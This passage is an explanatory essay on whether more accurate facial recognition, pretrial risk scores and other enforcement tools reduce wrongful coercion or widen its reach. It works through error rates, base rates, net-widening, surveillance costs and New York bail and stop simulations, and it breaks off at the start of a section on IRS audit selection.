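# Whether more accurate policing, bail and enforcement tools reduce wrongful harm or widen state coercion

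## What accuracy and reach mean, and how they can move apart

Governments increasingly use software to help decide whom the police stop, whom judges jail before trial and whom officials monitor or investigate. Supporters of more accurate software argue that it spares innocent people. Critics answer that it brings more people under state coercion, even where it makes fewer mistakes.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, support algorithmic tools because people decide badly on their own. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points above the strictest fifth, and defendants get a lenient or strict judge by luck. They argue that a carefully built formula can do better, but concede that builders often do the job badly. The British government makes a blunter case in the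 Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which promises new safeguards and a watchdog, and credits the technology with helping police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, disagrees. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* calls face recognition too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Better software could not answer that objection, so the two sides are partly arguing about different quantities.

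Accuracy is how well a tool separates the people it is meant to find from everyone else. Reach is the number of people subject to a coercive measure and the range of matters for which the state uses it. Either can change without the other. A police force that buys better cameras can put them on the same streets as before or on every street in the city.

### From a camera scan to a jail cell

A camera scan is the lightest of the measures in dispute. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by, in real time, with a watchlist of people the system is told to look for. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a challenge to such cameras in South Wales, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales called the effect on each passer-by negligible and declined to add the effects up, because the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". But the claimant had complained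 about only two deployments, and the judges accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require weighing the effect on everyone. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies, warns that matches collected over time could also form a dossier of one person's activities, preferences and associations.

A fine takes money but not liberty. A stop keeps a person face to face with an officer for some minutes. An electronic monitor, often a GPS device, lets the wearer live at home while officials track their movements, sometimes for months and sometimes with an order not to leave the house. Arrest puts a person in custody. Jail, the last of these, is in the United States a local lock-up for people awaiting trial or serving a year or less. The average stay is 31 days, according to the official US count (Zeng 2026, *Jail Inmates in 2024*), and people can lose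 a job or a home in much less time.

The order is rough, since six months on a monitor may be a greater burden than one night in a cell. It also leaves out what would otherwise have happened to the person. Using a monitor in place of jail reduces state control over that person and is called substitution. When monitors are instead put on people who would have gone home free, more people come under state control, which criminologists call net-widening.

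### Bail and pretrial detention

Much of the evidence on scoring tools comes from American bail hearings. A day or two after an arrest, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. In many places these hearings last between ten seconds and a few minutes, according to *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021). The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular reporting or a monitor, refuse release, or set money bail. Money bail is a sum that the defendant puts up to go free and generally forfeits by missing court or committing a new offence. Defendants without the cash can turn to a commercial bondsman, who typically charges 10 percent of the bail as a fee and guarantees the rest. Those who cannot afford the fee stay in jail.

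Pretrial detention, meaning jail before any conviction, therefore happens either because a judge refuses release or because the defendant cannot pay bail. The second reason is much more common. Among felony defendants (those facing serious charges) in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 34 percent were held on unpaid bail, while judges had refused release to 4 percent. Those shares are old, but many people are still jailed before conviction. Zeng counts 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails in mid-2024, 68 percent of everyone there.

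The judge is supposed to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk of a missed court date and, in most states since the 1970s, the risk of a new crime. Of felony defendants released by judges in 2009, 17 percent missed a court date and 16 percent were rearrested within a year. A risk assessment tool is a formula that scores how likely a person is to miss court or be rearrested. The Public Safety Assessment, which is widely used in the United States, uses age and criminal record to produce two scores from one to six and a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

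A score is a prediction, and local officials make a separate policy choice about what action to recommend for each score. New Jersey and San Francisco use high scores on the Public Safety Assessment to recommend detention, although its sponsors now state that the tool provides no recommendation about whether to detain anyone.

### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A false positive is a person the tool flags wrongly, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but didn't. In face matching, these are a wrong match and a missed match. In bail, they are a defendant who is jailed but would have done no harm if released, and a defendant who is released and commits a serious crime. Most tools produce a score, such as a similarity score for faces, and flag anyone who scores above a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives,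 without any change to the tool itself.

Data from New Mexico illustrate the trade-off. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, followed 15,134 felony defendants released before trial in the county around Albuquerque. Prosecutors charged 455 of them, or 3 percent, with a new violent felony during that time. This 3 percent is the base rate, the share of people checked who have the outcome being predicted. The table shows how well the Public Safety Assessment would have identified those 455 if the county had flagged everyone, only the top risk category, or only people in that category who also had the violence flag.

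| | Everyone | Top risk category | Top category plus violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 15,134 | 2,387 | 710 |
| Correctly flagged (new violent felony charge) | 455 | 111 | 47 |
| False positives (no such charge) | 14,679 | 2,276 | 663 |
| False negatives (charged but not flagged) | 0 | 344 | 408 |
| Precision | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 15.5% | 4.5% |

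Precision is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people the tool flags, where "innocent" means only that the person is not someone the tool is meant to detect. Also requiring the violence flag would avoid 1,613 false alarms but miss 64 more of the 455. Even this stricter rule would jail about 15 people for each one who went on to face a violent felony charge.

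People often confuse the two percentages, partly because authors use the same name for both. The 71 percent "false-positive rate" that Moore and colleagues report for the top category is the share of flagged people who faced no new charge of any kind. Counting any new charge as a correct flag is a broader target than the table uses, and it raises precision in that category from under 5 percent to 29 percent. Choosing which outcome to predict therefore matters as much as choosing the threshold.

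The same confusion came up in the South Wales litigation. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no racial bias because nearly all the people behind both the true and the false alerts were white. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the officer did not know the racial make-up of the crowds that had walked past the cameras. Without that information, nobody could work out how often the cameras flagged innocent people of each group.

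Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of sought people whom the tool flags and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of the people it is looking for and 1 percent of everyone else. If one person in ten is a target, 91 percent of its flags are right. If one in a thousand is, the figure drops to 8 percent. This is why more of a tool's flags can be wrong when it is tuned in one place and used in another. The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* compared the data behind the Public Safety Assessment with data from Cook County, Illinois. In the first, 55 percent of people with the top score for new crime faced rearrest, while the figure in Cook County was 24 percent. Counting rearrests in one place and charges in the other may explain some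 of that gap, but probably less than half.

The New Mexico numbers also have weaknesses. They use charges to measure crime, but victims report only about half of aggravated assaults to the police, and a Los Angeles study found that under a third of pretrial rearrests had led to a conviction. Judges had already jailed some of the defendants with the strongest evidence against them, so the tool may look less precise than it would be across everyone arrested. Low precision does not show that judges would do better without the tool. Desmarais and colleagues review the dispute over pretrial scoring and cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than unaided human judgment, including in predicting violence.

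The public also sees mistaken releases more easily than mistaken detentions. A killing by a released defendant makes the news, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have harmed anyone if released. Moore and colleagues argue that this pushes politicians towards wider detention, which in the terms used here means a lower threshold and more false positives.

### How wrongful coercion adds up

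Wrongful harm is coercion of a person who should not have been subject to it under the rule being applied. The basic count is a product:

wrongful cases = innocent people checked × false positive rate × chance that a flag leads to action.

Suppose police check 10,000 innocent people with a tool that wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and officers stop half of those flagged. That makes 100 false flags and 50 wrongful stops. A new tool wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, but because it is cheap and trusted, police use it on a million innocent people, which produces 1,000 false flags and 500 wrongful stops. Wrongful stops rise tenfold even though each person checked is a tenth as likely to be wrongly stopped. If officers act on the same share of flags, wrongful stops fall only if the number of checks grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Cameras make it easy to check large numbers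 of people. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

The chance that a flag leads to action has little to do with the software. In South Wales, two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached the person. A rule like that can substantially reduce wrongful stops, though the Court of Appeal pointed out that people also make mistakes, notoriously when they identify strangers. The safeguard can also be missing. Retrospective facial recognition searches a photo database for a face from an earlier image and returns candidates. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated such candidates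 as grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. If officers trust a better tool more and check its results less, the chance that a flag leads to action rises as the false positive rate falls.

For database searches, the first factor is instead the number of searches the police run for people whose picture is not in the database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, calculates the false positive rate over these searches, which should return no candidate above the threshold. Each one can wrongly match any innocent person whose picture is in the database.

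The formula counts cases without weighting them by severity. It gives the same total for five hundred mistaken stops as for five hundred mistaken months in jail, so totals are comparable only within one kind of measure.

### Fewer errors, fewer victims, fewer people coerced

Arguments about these tools often conflate whether a tool errs less often, whether fewer people suffer wrongful harm, and whether the state coerces fewer people overall. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a police force checks 10,000 innocent people, wrongly stops 100 of them, and correctly stops 40 wanted people. It then adopts a tool with a tenth of the error rate and checks five times as many people. Wrongful stops halve to 50, but correct stops rise to 200, so total stops rise from 140 to 250. Supporters who cite the fewer errors and wrongful stops and critics who cite the rise in total stops are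 both correct. The total can also fall without a better tool. When the New Mexico county requires the violence flag, the number flagged drops from 2,387 to 710.

Whether a larger total is bad depends on who is in it and why. One of the Croydon arrests led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender, which few people would consider a harm. But a correct identification shows only that the state has found the person it was looking for. The Court of Appeal held the South Wales deployments unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also faulted the force for never checking the software for bias, but its objection to officers' discretion would have applied even if every alert had been correct.

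The rule itself can also be at fault. Some New Mexico legislators wanted courts to presume that anyone facing certain serious charges was dangerous. In the New Mexico data, 5,137 of the 5,986 released defendants originally charged with a violent felony faced no new charge. If the rule were to jail only dangerous people, jailing those 5,137 would mean many errors. But if the rule were to jail everyone charged with a violent felony, a computer could jail all of them without error, and the count of wrongful harm would be zero.

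Money bail works in a similar way, since a court can jail a defendant for not paying without misidentifying anyone. In 2014 the New Mexico Supreme Court ruled that the detention of a man accused of murder violated the state constitution. He had spent two years and four months in jail because he could not afford a $250,000 bond, and no one had contradicted the evidence that he would not be a danger if released under strict conditions.

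## Theory: when a better tool means fewer people coerced and when it means more

Suppose police arrest 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom would commit an offence if released before trial. Tool A labels 3,000 people high-risk, and 40 percent of them (1,200) would offend. Tool B labels 2,500 people high-risk, and 60 percent of them (1,500) would offend. B is more accurate on every measure. Switching from A to B could jail more people or fewer, depending on the rule judges follow.

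The table applies three rules to each tool and to a hypothetical perfect tool. It counts one offence per person. "Needlessly" means that the person would not have offended.

| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail anyone whose risk is above 50% | 0 jailed | 2,500 jailed, 1,000 needlessly | 2,000 jailed, 0 needlessly |
| Jail 2,500 people | 2,500 jailed, 1,500 needlessly | 2,500 jailed, 1,000 needlessly | 2,500 jailed, 500 needlessly |
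| Jail enough people to prevent 1,200 offences | 3,000 jailed, 1,800 needlessly | 2,000 jailed, 800 needlessly | 1,200 jailed, 0 needlessly |

Under the 50 percent rule, Tool A jails nobody because its riskiest group reaches only 40 percent. Tool B puts 2,500 people above the threshold and prevents 1,500 offences, but also causes 1,000 needless detentions that the worse tool would have avoided. A court that always fills its 2,500 jail beds detains the same number of people with either tool, but makes 500 fewer mistakes with Tool B. If the court has a crime target instead, Tool B lets it meet that target with 1,000 fewer people in jail.

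A more accurate tool can also reduce detention when judges jail everyone above a fixed risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent. Tool A's low-risk group contains 800 future offenders among 7,000 people, or 11 percent, so judges using A jail all 10,000 defendants. Tool B's low-risk group contains 500 among 7,500, or 7 percent, so judges using B release those 7,500. The effect depends on whether the threshold is above or below the base rate, which is 20 percent here. With no tool, every defendant looks like a 20 percent risk. Judges with a threshold below 20 percent would therefore jail everyone, and a tool can only reduce detention. Judges with a threshold above 20 percent would jail nobody, so a tool can only increase it.

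The bar for detention depends on how officials weigh safety against liberty. If preventing an offence has value *v* and jailing someone needlessly does harm *c*, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *v*). The bar is 50 percent for officials who weigh the two equally and 10 percent for those who give the offence nine times as much weight. A better tool therefore does most for liberty in places that jail people readily, while in places that jail reluctantly it may improve safety by increasing detention. *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing* (Manski and Nagin, 2017) uses a formal model to examine a similar trade-off in street policing, between public safety and community trust.

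In practice, officials mix these rules because jail beds are limited, statutes set a standard of proof, and voters remember crimes. The example also assumes that officials want to jail only people who would offend, which formal models of repression do not assume.

### Fewer mistakes and lighter punishment

The economic case that accuracy narrows coercion comes from work on courts. Louis Kaplow developed it in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994). Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, published the same year, examines why reducing error is worth paying for and how it changes the best probability and size of punishment.

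The argument runs through deterrence. In the standard model, a person weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment it would add. Say that officials investigate a given person with probability *q*, that they punish a guilty person they investigate with probability *h* and an innocent one with probability *f*, and that the punishment is *S*. Offending then adds

*q* × *S* × (*h* − *f*)

to the punishment a person can expect. Punishing innocent people therefore weakens deterrence as well as harming them, because obeying the law no longer keeps anyone safe.

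Suppose a court convicts 80 percent of the guilty people it tries and 20 percent of the innocent ones, and the sentence is 12 months. Better evidence changes those figures to 90 and 10 percent. The gap grows from 60 points to 80, so a nine-month sentence deters as well as the 12-month one did. If the court tries 200 guilty and 1,000 innocent people, the total time served falls from 4,320 months to 2,520, and the time served by innocent people falls from 2,400 months to 900. The government could instead keep the 12-month sentence and investigate a quarter fewer people with the same deterrent effect.

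But the argument needs a government that makes that cut, holding deterrence constant and taking the gain as less punishment, like the court with a crime target. Suppose legislators leave the sentence at 12 months and the court mostly tries guilty people, say 1,000 of them and 200 innocent ones. Convictions then rise from 840 to 920 unless the stronger deterrent reduces the number of offenders. Supporters can fairly reply that the extra convictions are all of guilty people and that half as many innocent people are convicted. Shorter sentences or fewer searches after evidence improves would support the economic argument, while unchanged sentences and more searches would count against it.

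The model also fits trials and fines better than bail, where judges jail people to prevent harm, not to punish them. Accuracy also costs money, and Kaplow's *Accuracy in Adjudication* (1998) treats it as a trade-off whose benefits vary greatly by context. Kaplow (2024) points out that spending a country's whole income on finding the truth in one lawsuit would be ruinous, and that truth has no obvious unit of measurement. Minimising the number of errors, or aiming at some ratio of right to wrong findings, does not solve that problem.

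### Milder measures that add to the harsh ones

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied reforms whose supporters expected the state to do less. In the 1960s and 1970s, American and British officials set up hostels, community service and "diversion" schemes to keep offenders, especially young ones, out of institutions. In *The Punitive City* (1979), Cohen concluded that these schemes mostly supplemented the old system. Some intensified control over people already in it, which he called "thinning the mesh", and others brought in new people, which he called "widening the net".

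Police officers used to either let a juvenile go, as they did in most encounters, or start formal proceedings. Diversion also let them refer juveniles to a programme, including those they would once have let go. A survey of 11 Californian projects found that 51 percent of clients had actually left the system, while the rest received more processing than they otherwise would have. An English study of community service orders found that about half of the offenders would otherwise have gone into custody.

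Replacing custody half the time may still reduce the total burden on offenders, though Cohen presented these figures as evidence of failure. If a share *s* of people on the milder measure would otherwise have faced the harsher one, and we ignore any small penalty the others would have received, the total burden falls when the milder measure is less than *s* times as burdensome as the harsher one. At 51 percent, a programme reduces the total burden if it is less than about half as bad as custody, which many offenders would say it is.

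The calculation looks worse once some people fail the programme. Cohen noted that a juvenile could be put in custody for skipping a therapy group or being uncooperative, without committing a new offence. If 20 percent of participants end up serving the custodial term, whether or not they would have faced it without the programme, the programme has to be less than 31 percent as bad as custody to do less harm overall. He also noted that many schemes processed people on an assumption or admission of guilt, with few legal safeguards, so some participants may have been innocent.

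None of those schemes depended on a more accurate tool. The link to accuracy is clearer in Cohen's 1985 book, *Visions of Social Control*. According to Ewick's review essay, it depicts professionals who test and diagnose people, create ever more elaborate categories, and widen the net as they fill them. A risk score sorts people into categories with little effort. A judge who could only release or jail people now sees a middle group, for whom electronic monitoring seems the natural measure. Some of that group would otherwise have gone to jail, and some would have gone home.

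Net-widening happens only when officials keep the harsh option and can choose whom to put on the mild one. Massachusetts gave up the harsh option when it closed its juvenile institutions, and Cohen treats it as an exception. Elsewhere, a national assessment of US juvenile corrections found that the number of young people locked up generally rose with the number of community facilities. This is weak evidence of net-widening, since places with more youth crime might build more of both. A better test compares people on the new measure with similar people before it existed. If 100 people go onto monitors and the jail holds about 100 fewer people than it otherwise would, the monitors are replacing jail. If the jail holds only ten fewer, most of the people on monitors would not have been in jail anyway.

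### The falling price of watching people

The cost of surveillance used to limit its use even where the law did not. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court found that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, because following someone for weeks took a large team and only an unusually important case could justify it.

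In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what federal agents would spend, excluding equipment, to track one person for 28 days by different methods.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
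| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper still needs two agents on duty around the clock, so it saves a lot of money without changing the scale of what police can do. GPS needs agents only to install and remove the device. For the price of one covert pursuit, police can track 770 cars by GPS. Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the old one did. They admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

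Greater accuracy also reduces the work needed to find each offender. If 5 percent of a tool's flags are right, officers check 20 people for each offender they find. At 50 percent, they check two. That tenfold reduction makes it worthwhile to carry out searches on quieter streets and for lesser offences that police would not have bothered with before. It can also extend surveillance to weaker suspects. A force that can pursue only one person picks its strongest suspect, while a force that can track 50 is likely to include people it has less reason to suspect, however precisely the device locates their cars.

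The argument assumes that police spend at least part of the saving on more surveillance. They might not, because someone has to review the data, and the estimates leave out that cost. Some cheap tracking also replaces expensive tracking that police would have done anyway. Bankston and Soltani cite a news report that after *Jones* the FBI used teams of six to eight agents in place of GPS in many cases, which suggests that it thought those suspects worth the money. Another common objection is that the argument treats police efficiency as a constitutional violation. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency and object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits to match. The most useful evidence would be a count of people tracked before and after the price drop, along with the seriousness of their cases. A survey they quote found that 83 percent of more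 than 70 police agencies used GPS tracking, but this doesn't show how many people each agency tracked.

### Meeting the legal standard

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Courts have declined to define this standard as a percentage, and they do not require guilt to be more likely than not. A more accurate tool can meet the standard in cases where a less accurate one could not.

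In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 100 wanted people, a camera like the tool described earlier flags 90 of them and about 1,000 others. Only 8 percent of its flags are right, so a careful officer would not arrest anybody on a flag alone. A new camera finds the same 90 but makes only about 100 false flags, so 47 percent of its flags are right. If a court accepts that as probable cause and officers arrest all 190 flagged people, the better camera leads to about 100 wrongful arrests, compared with none from the worse one.

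This happens only if officers already followed the standard. The Jacksonville officers who treated face-search candidates as grounds for arrest did not, and in a force like theirs the new camera would cut wrongful arrests from about 1,000 to 100. The result also depends on a flag being enough evidence for an arrest. Requiring officers to find independent evidence before any arrest would remove most of the danger, although they might still stop all 190 people to look for it. To test the argument, an auditor would need to know what other evidence officers had against each person they arrested, under both the old camera and the new one.

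A very precise tool may not be subject to the standard at all. The US Supreme Court has held that a sniff by a drug-detection dog in a public place is not a search, because it reveals only contraband. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, an article in the *Connecticut Law Review*, applies that reasoning to tools that find illegal content on a phone without exposing anything else on it. It argues that, under existing law, the government could eventually detect every offence without violating the Fourth Amendment. The main argument for such a tool is that innocent people would lose very little privacy to it. Courts could also refuse to extend the reasoning. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that bringing a drug dog to the front porch of a house is a search, and in *Jones* judges adjusted the rules to a new device. Rulings on phone-scanning software would show whether courts are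 inclined to extend the reasoning or limit it.

A reputation for accuracy can have a similar effect on people who are not judges. Cohen observed that officials use a programme more, and on more people, when it appears more benign and successful. Judges who were equally reluctant to send children to a reformatory and to let them go with nothing were naturally enthusiastic about such programmes. Politicians may feel the same about cameras. A politician who would have refused to let police scan a market with an error-prone system has one less reason to refuse when errors are rare.

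That matters only where people held back because of errors, and Guariglia, for one, would reject face recognition however accurate it was. The reputation may also be deserved, and voters who approve wider use of a tool because it seldom makes mistakes may have judged it correctly. Changes in the list of permitted uses would help test the worry about legitimacy. If a force adds minor offences to its watchlists soon after a good test result, the worry gains support, particularly if the price did not change at the same time. A list that stays confined to serious crime would count against it.

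### When targeting backfires

In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that even when a better tool catches more of the right people, crime can rise. He criticizes economists who defended profiling by its hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. In a leading model by John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, police search whichever group has the higher hit rate until the rates are equal. But the police are meant to reduce crime, and people who notice that they are less likely to be searched may offend more.

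In a hypothetical town, 5 percent of the 8,000 people in the majority group offend, as do 10 percent of the 2,000 people in the minority group. Police can search 1,000 people.

| | Police search both groups equally | Police target the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority searched | 800 | 400 |
| Minority searched | 200 | 600 |
| Majority offending rate | 5% | 6% |
| Minority offending rate | 10% | 9% |
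| Searches that find an offender | 60 | 78 |
| Total offenders in the town | 600 | 660 |
| Innocent minority members searched | 180 | 546 |

The hit rate rises from 6 to 7.8 percent, and police search slightly fewer innocent people overall, but three times as many innocent members of the minority. There are also 60 more offenders, because the majority is large and offends more when searched less, while the minority hardly reduces its offending when searched more. Targeting would reduce crime in this town if the minority's offending rate fell below 6 percent.

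The same numbers produce what Harcourt calls the ratchet effect. When police target the minority, its members make up 27 percent of offenders but 69 percent of those police catch. If police allocate next year's searches in proportion to this year's catch, they will search 690 members of the minority instead of 600, and the records will look even more lopsided.

Whether profiling helps or hurts depends on elasticity, meaning how strongly each group's offending responds to policing, and hardly anyone has measured it. Harcourt concedes that the data on highway searches contain no measures of elasticity or of comparative offending. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admires the model, writes in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. But without elasticities there is equally little reason to think it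 hurts. Moskos, a sociologist and former police officer, finds the claim more intriguing in theory than in practice.

The best reply is that police can change what they aim for. Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, argues that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly, and police who took elasticity into account would not make the mistake in the table. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, makes the related point that the ratchet depends on police using skewed records without fully accounting for the bias, when they could use an unbiased sample instead. These replies are sound in principle but require data that police do not have. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim (2008), in *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities*, accept this limit and look for a strategy that keeps crime tolerable even if the estimates are badly wrong,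 using drivers who run red lights as their example.

Harcourt's model also concerns deterrence, so it is a weaker argument against jailing people, where the aim is to keep a dangerous person off the street regardless of how others respond. For searches and patrols, a trial could settle whether the model holds in a given place by varying how often police search each group and measuring offending in both, using victim surveys rather than arrests. The model would hold if offending rose more in the group searched less than it fell in the group searched more.

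### Perfect enforcement of imperfect laws

Even a tool that makes no errors could increase punishment, because legislators set rules and penalties knowing that police will miss most breaches. Suppose a driver speeds 100 times a year, police catch one of those trips, and the fine is $200. Cameras that catch every trip would raise the driver's yearly fines from $200 to $20,000, even with no false positives. Keeping the expected cost of speeding the same would mean cutting the fine to $2. This is the same condition as in Kaplow's argument, that better detection reduces punishment only if someone lowers the penalty.

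Legal scholars were discussing perfect enforcement well before the current generation of tools. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) started from red-light cameras and software that searches for illegal music files. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society summarised the main worries (Stanford CIS, 2010). Jonathan Zittrain feared that perfect enforcement would lock in mistaken laws and upset the balance of power between government and citizen. Lawrence Lessig had worried earlier that nobody can practise civil disobedience if technology makes the forbidden act impossible. In the summary's example, Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus. Lessig's point applies to tools that block conduct and much less to tools that detect it, since a camera on the bus would have left Parks free to sit down and be arrested. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) argues that perfect enforcement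 impedes the development of legal systems, which is close to Zittrain's worry about mistakes.

Perhaps some breaches should go unpunished even under good laws. Thomas (2024) sets aside limited police budgets and unjust statutes and still finds reasons to think the state has a duty not to enforce its own law, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) instead accept that automation could greatly increase enforcement and, using traffic law as their case, try to set out principles for ideal enforcement.

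The Stanford summary raises the question of whether anyone who could prevent all murders would decline to do so. Few would, so the objection is weak for serious violence. It is strong for minor, vague or outdated offences and for penalties that assume rare detection. Partial enforcement also lets officers choose whom to punish, and that discretion was a large part of what the Court of Appeal disliked in South Wales. A camera that fines every speeding driver also fines public officials, who might then push for a higher speed limit. The objection loses much of its force if legislators repeal or soften rules once detection improves, but gains force where offences and fines stay the same while more people are punished.

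## Simulations and randomised trials of better predictions

Researchers have tested better predictions in two ways. In a simulation, they use old cases to estimate what would have happened if officials had followed a formula. In a randomised trial, they give officials a score in some cases, chosen at random, and compare the results with cases where they withheld it. The simulations show large possible gains, but there are fewer trials and their results are mixed.

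### New York's bail decisions

The best-known simulation, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on facts available to the judge, such as criminal record and current charge, to predict whether a defendant would miss court if released. New York law allowed bail judges to consider only that risk. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date in the New York data, so the cuts in "crime" that people quote from it are mainly cuts in missed court dates.

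The records show only what released defendants did, so it is hard to check a model that would release someone the judge jailed. It is easy to check one that would jail someone the judge released, and the judges did badly on that check. They released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to test whether judges knew the risk and accepted it. Because chance decides which judge a defendant gets, both groups see similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants as well as the model did, strict judges would jail everyone lenient judges jail, plus the riskiest of the defendants lenient judges release. Instead, the extra people strict judges jailed came from the whole range of risk. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their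 extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

The table shows the cost of this misranking. Each row gives the change relative to the most lenient fifth of judges.

| | Rise in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same fall in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
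| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same rise in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

A lenient judge had released everyone the model adds to the jail, so the records show what they did after release. These figures therefore don't rely on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

The headline result relies on estimated outcomes, because ranking all defendants by predicted risk would have meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how often those people would have missed court from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, if judges had followed the ranking and jailed as many people as before, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, judges could have jailed 41.8 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

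Filling the gaps this way could make the model look better than it is. A judge sees things the records omit, such as a defendant's manner, and may have jailed exactly the people who would have fled. The researchers found that the results stayed similar under fairly extreme assumptions about this hidden information. They also trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions. Releasing defendants in the order it predicted, starting with those judges were most likely to release, worked better than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual pattern in particular cases, they mostly made worse decisions.

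Both headline figures come from the same ranking, which does not determine how a court uses it. Crime falls by 24.7 percent if the court jails as many people as judges did, and jailing falls by 41.8 percent if the court holds crime constant. In the second case, the court jails 582 people for every 1,000 whom judges jailed. The 41.8 percent figure is therefore evidence that a city could jail fewer people without more missed court dates, but the city would have to choose to do so.

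Two further results help the supporters' case. The re-ranking could lower the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while reducing crime and jailing. The pattern also held in a separate set of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, where the model predicted both rearrest and missed court dates.

### Which stops find weapons

*Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) carries out a similar exercise for police stops in New York. Under stop-and-frisk, officers there briefly detained people on reasonable suspicion, a weaker standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. Nearly 90 percent of the people they stopped left without further action. The paper covers the 760,502 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Goel, Rao and Shroff trained a model on stops from 2009 and 2010, using only what an officer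 could have known before the stop, such as the place, the time and the reason for suspicion. They then applied it to 288,158 stops from the next two years.

In 43 percent of the later stops, the chance of finding a weapon was 1 percent or less. The 6 percent of stops most likely to yield a weapon, roughly 17,300, would have yielded half of the weapons. Finding 90 percent of them would have taken 58 percent of the stops, or about 167,000, so how far a city could cut stops depends on how many weapons it is willing to miss. Most of the weapons were knives, and only about a tenth were guns.

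A scoring rule with three weighted criteria found most of the weapons with 8 percent of the stops, so the gain did not depend on sophisticated software. Officers had been stopping many people on almost no evidence, and nearly any sensible ranking would have removed those stops. A disproportionate share of them were of Black and Hispanic people, so dropping them would also have narrowed the racial gap.

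This simulation could only have pointed towards fewer stops, because its data cover only people whom officers stopped. The model can remove people from that group but cannot add any. A real department with a good model might also use it to stop people whom its officers would otherwise have left alone.

Reported stops in New York fell by more than the simulation proposed. NYCLU (2019), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, counted 11,629 in 2017, 98 percent fewer than in 2011. Courts had rebuked the department over its stop-and-frisk tactics in 2013, and a force can stop fewer people without a model to rank them. Some of the fall may also reflect stops that went unrecorded, since Goel and colleagues already suspected that officers were failing to record a possibly large number.

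### Tax audits and the choice of what to predict

The burden of scrutiny can shift from one group to another even if the number of people scrutinised stays the same. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, on how it picks people to audit. They used about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Unlike the bail records, these data have no missing outcomes, because the agency learned the result for everyone in the sample.

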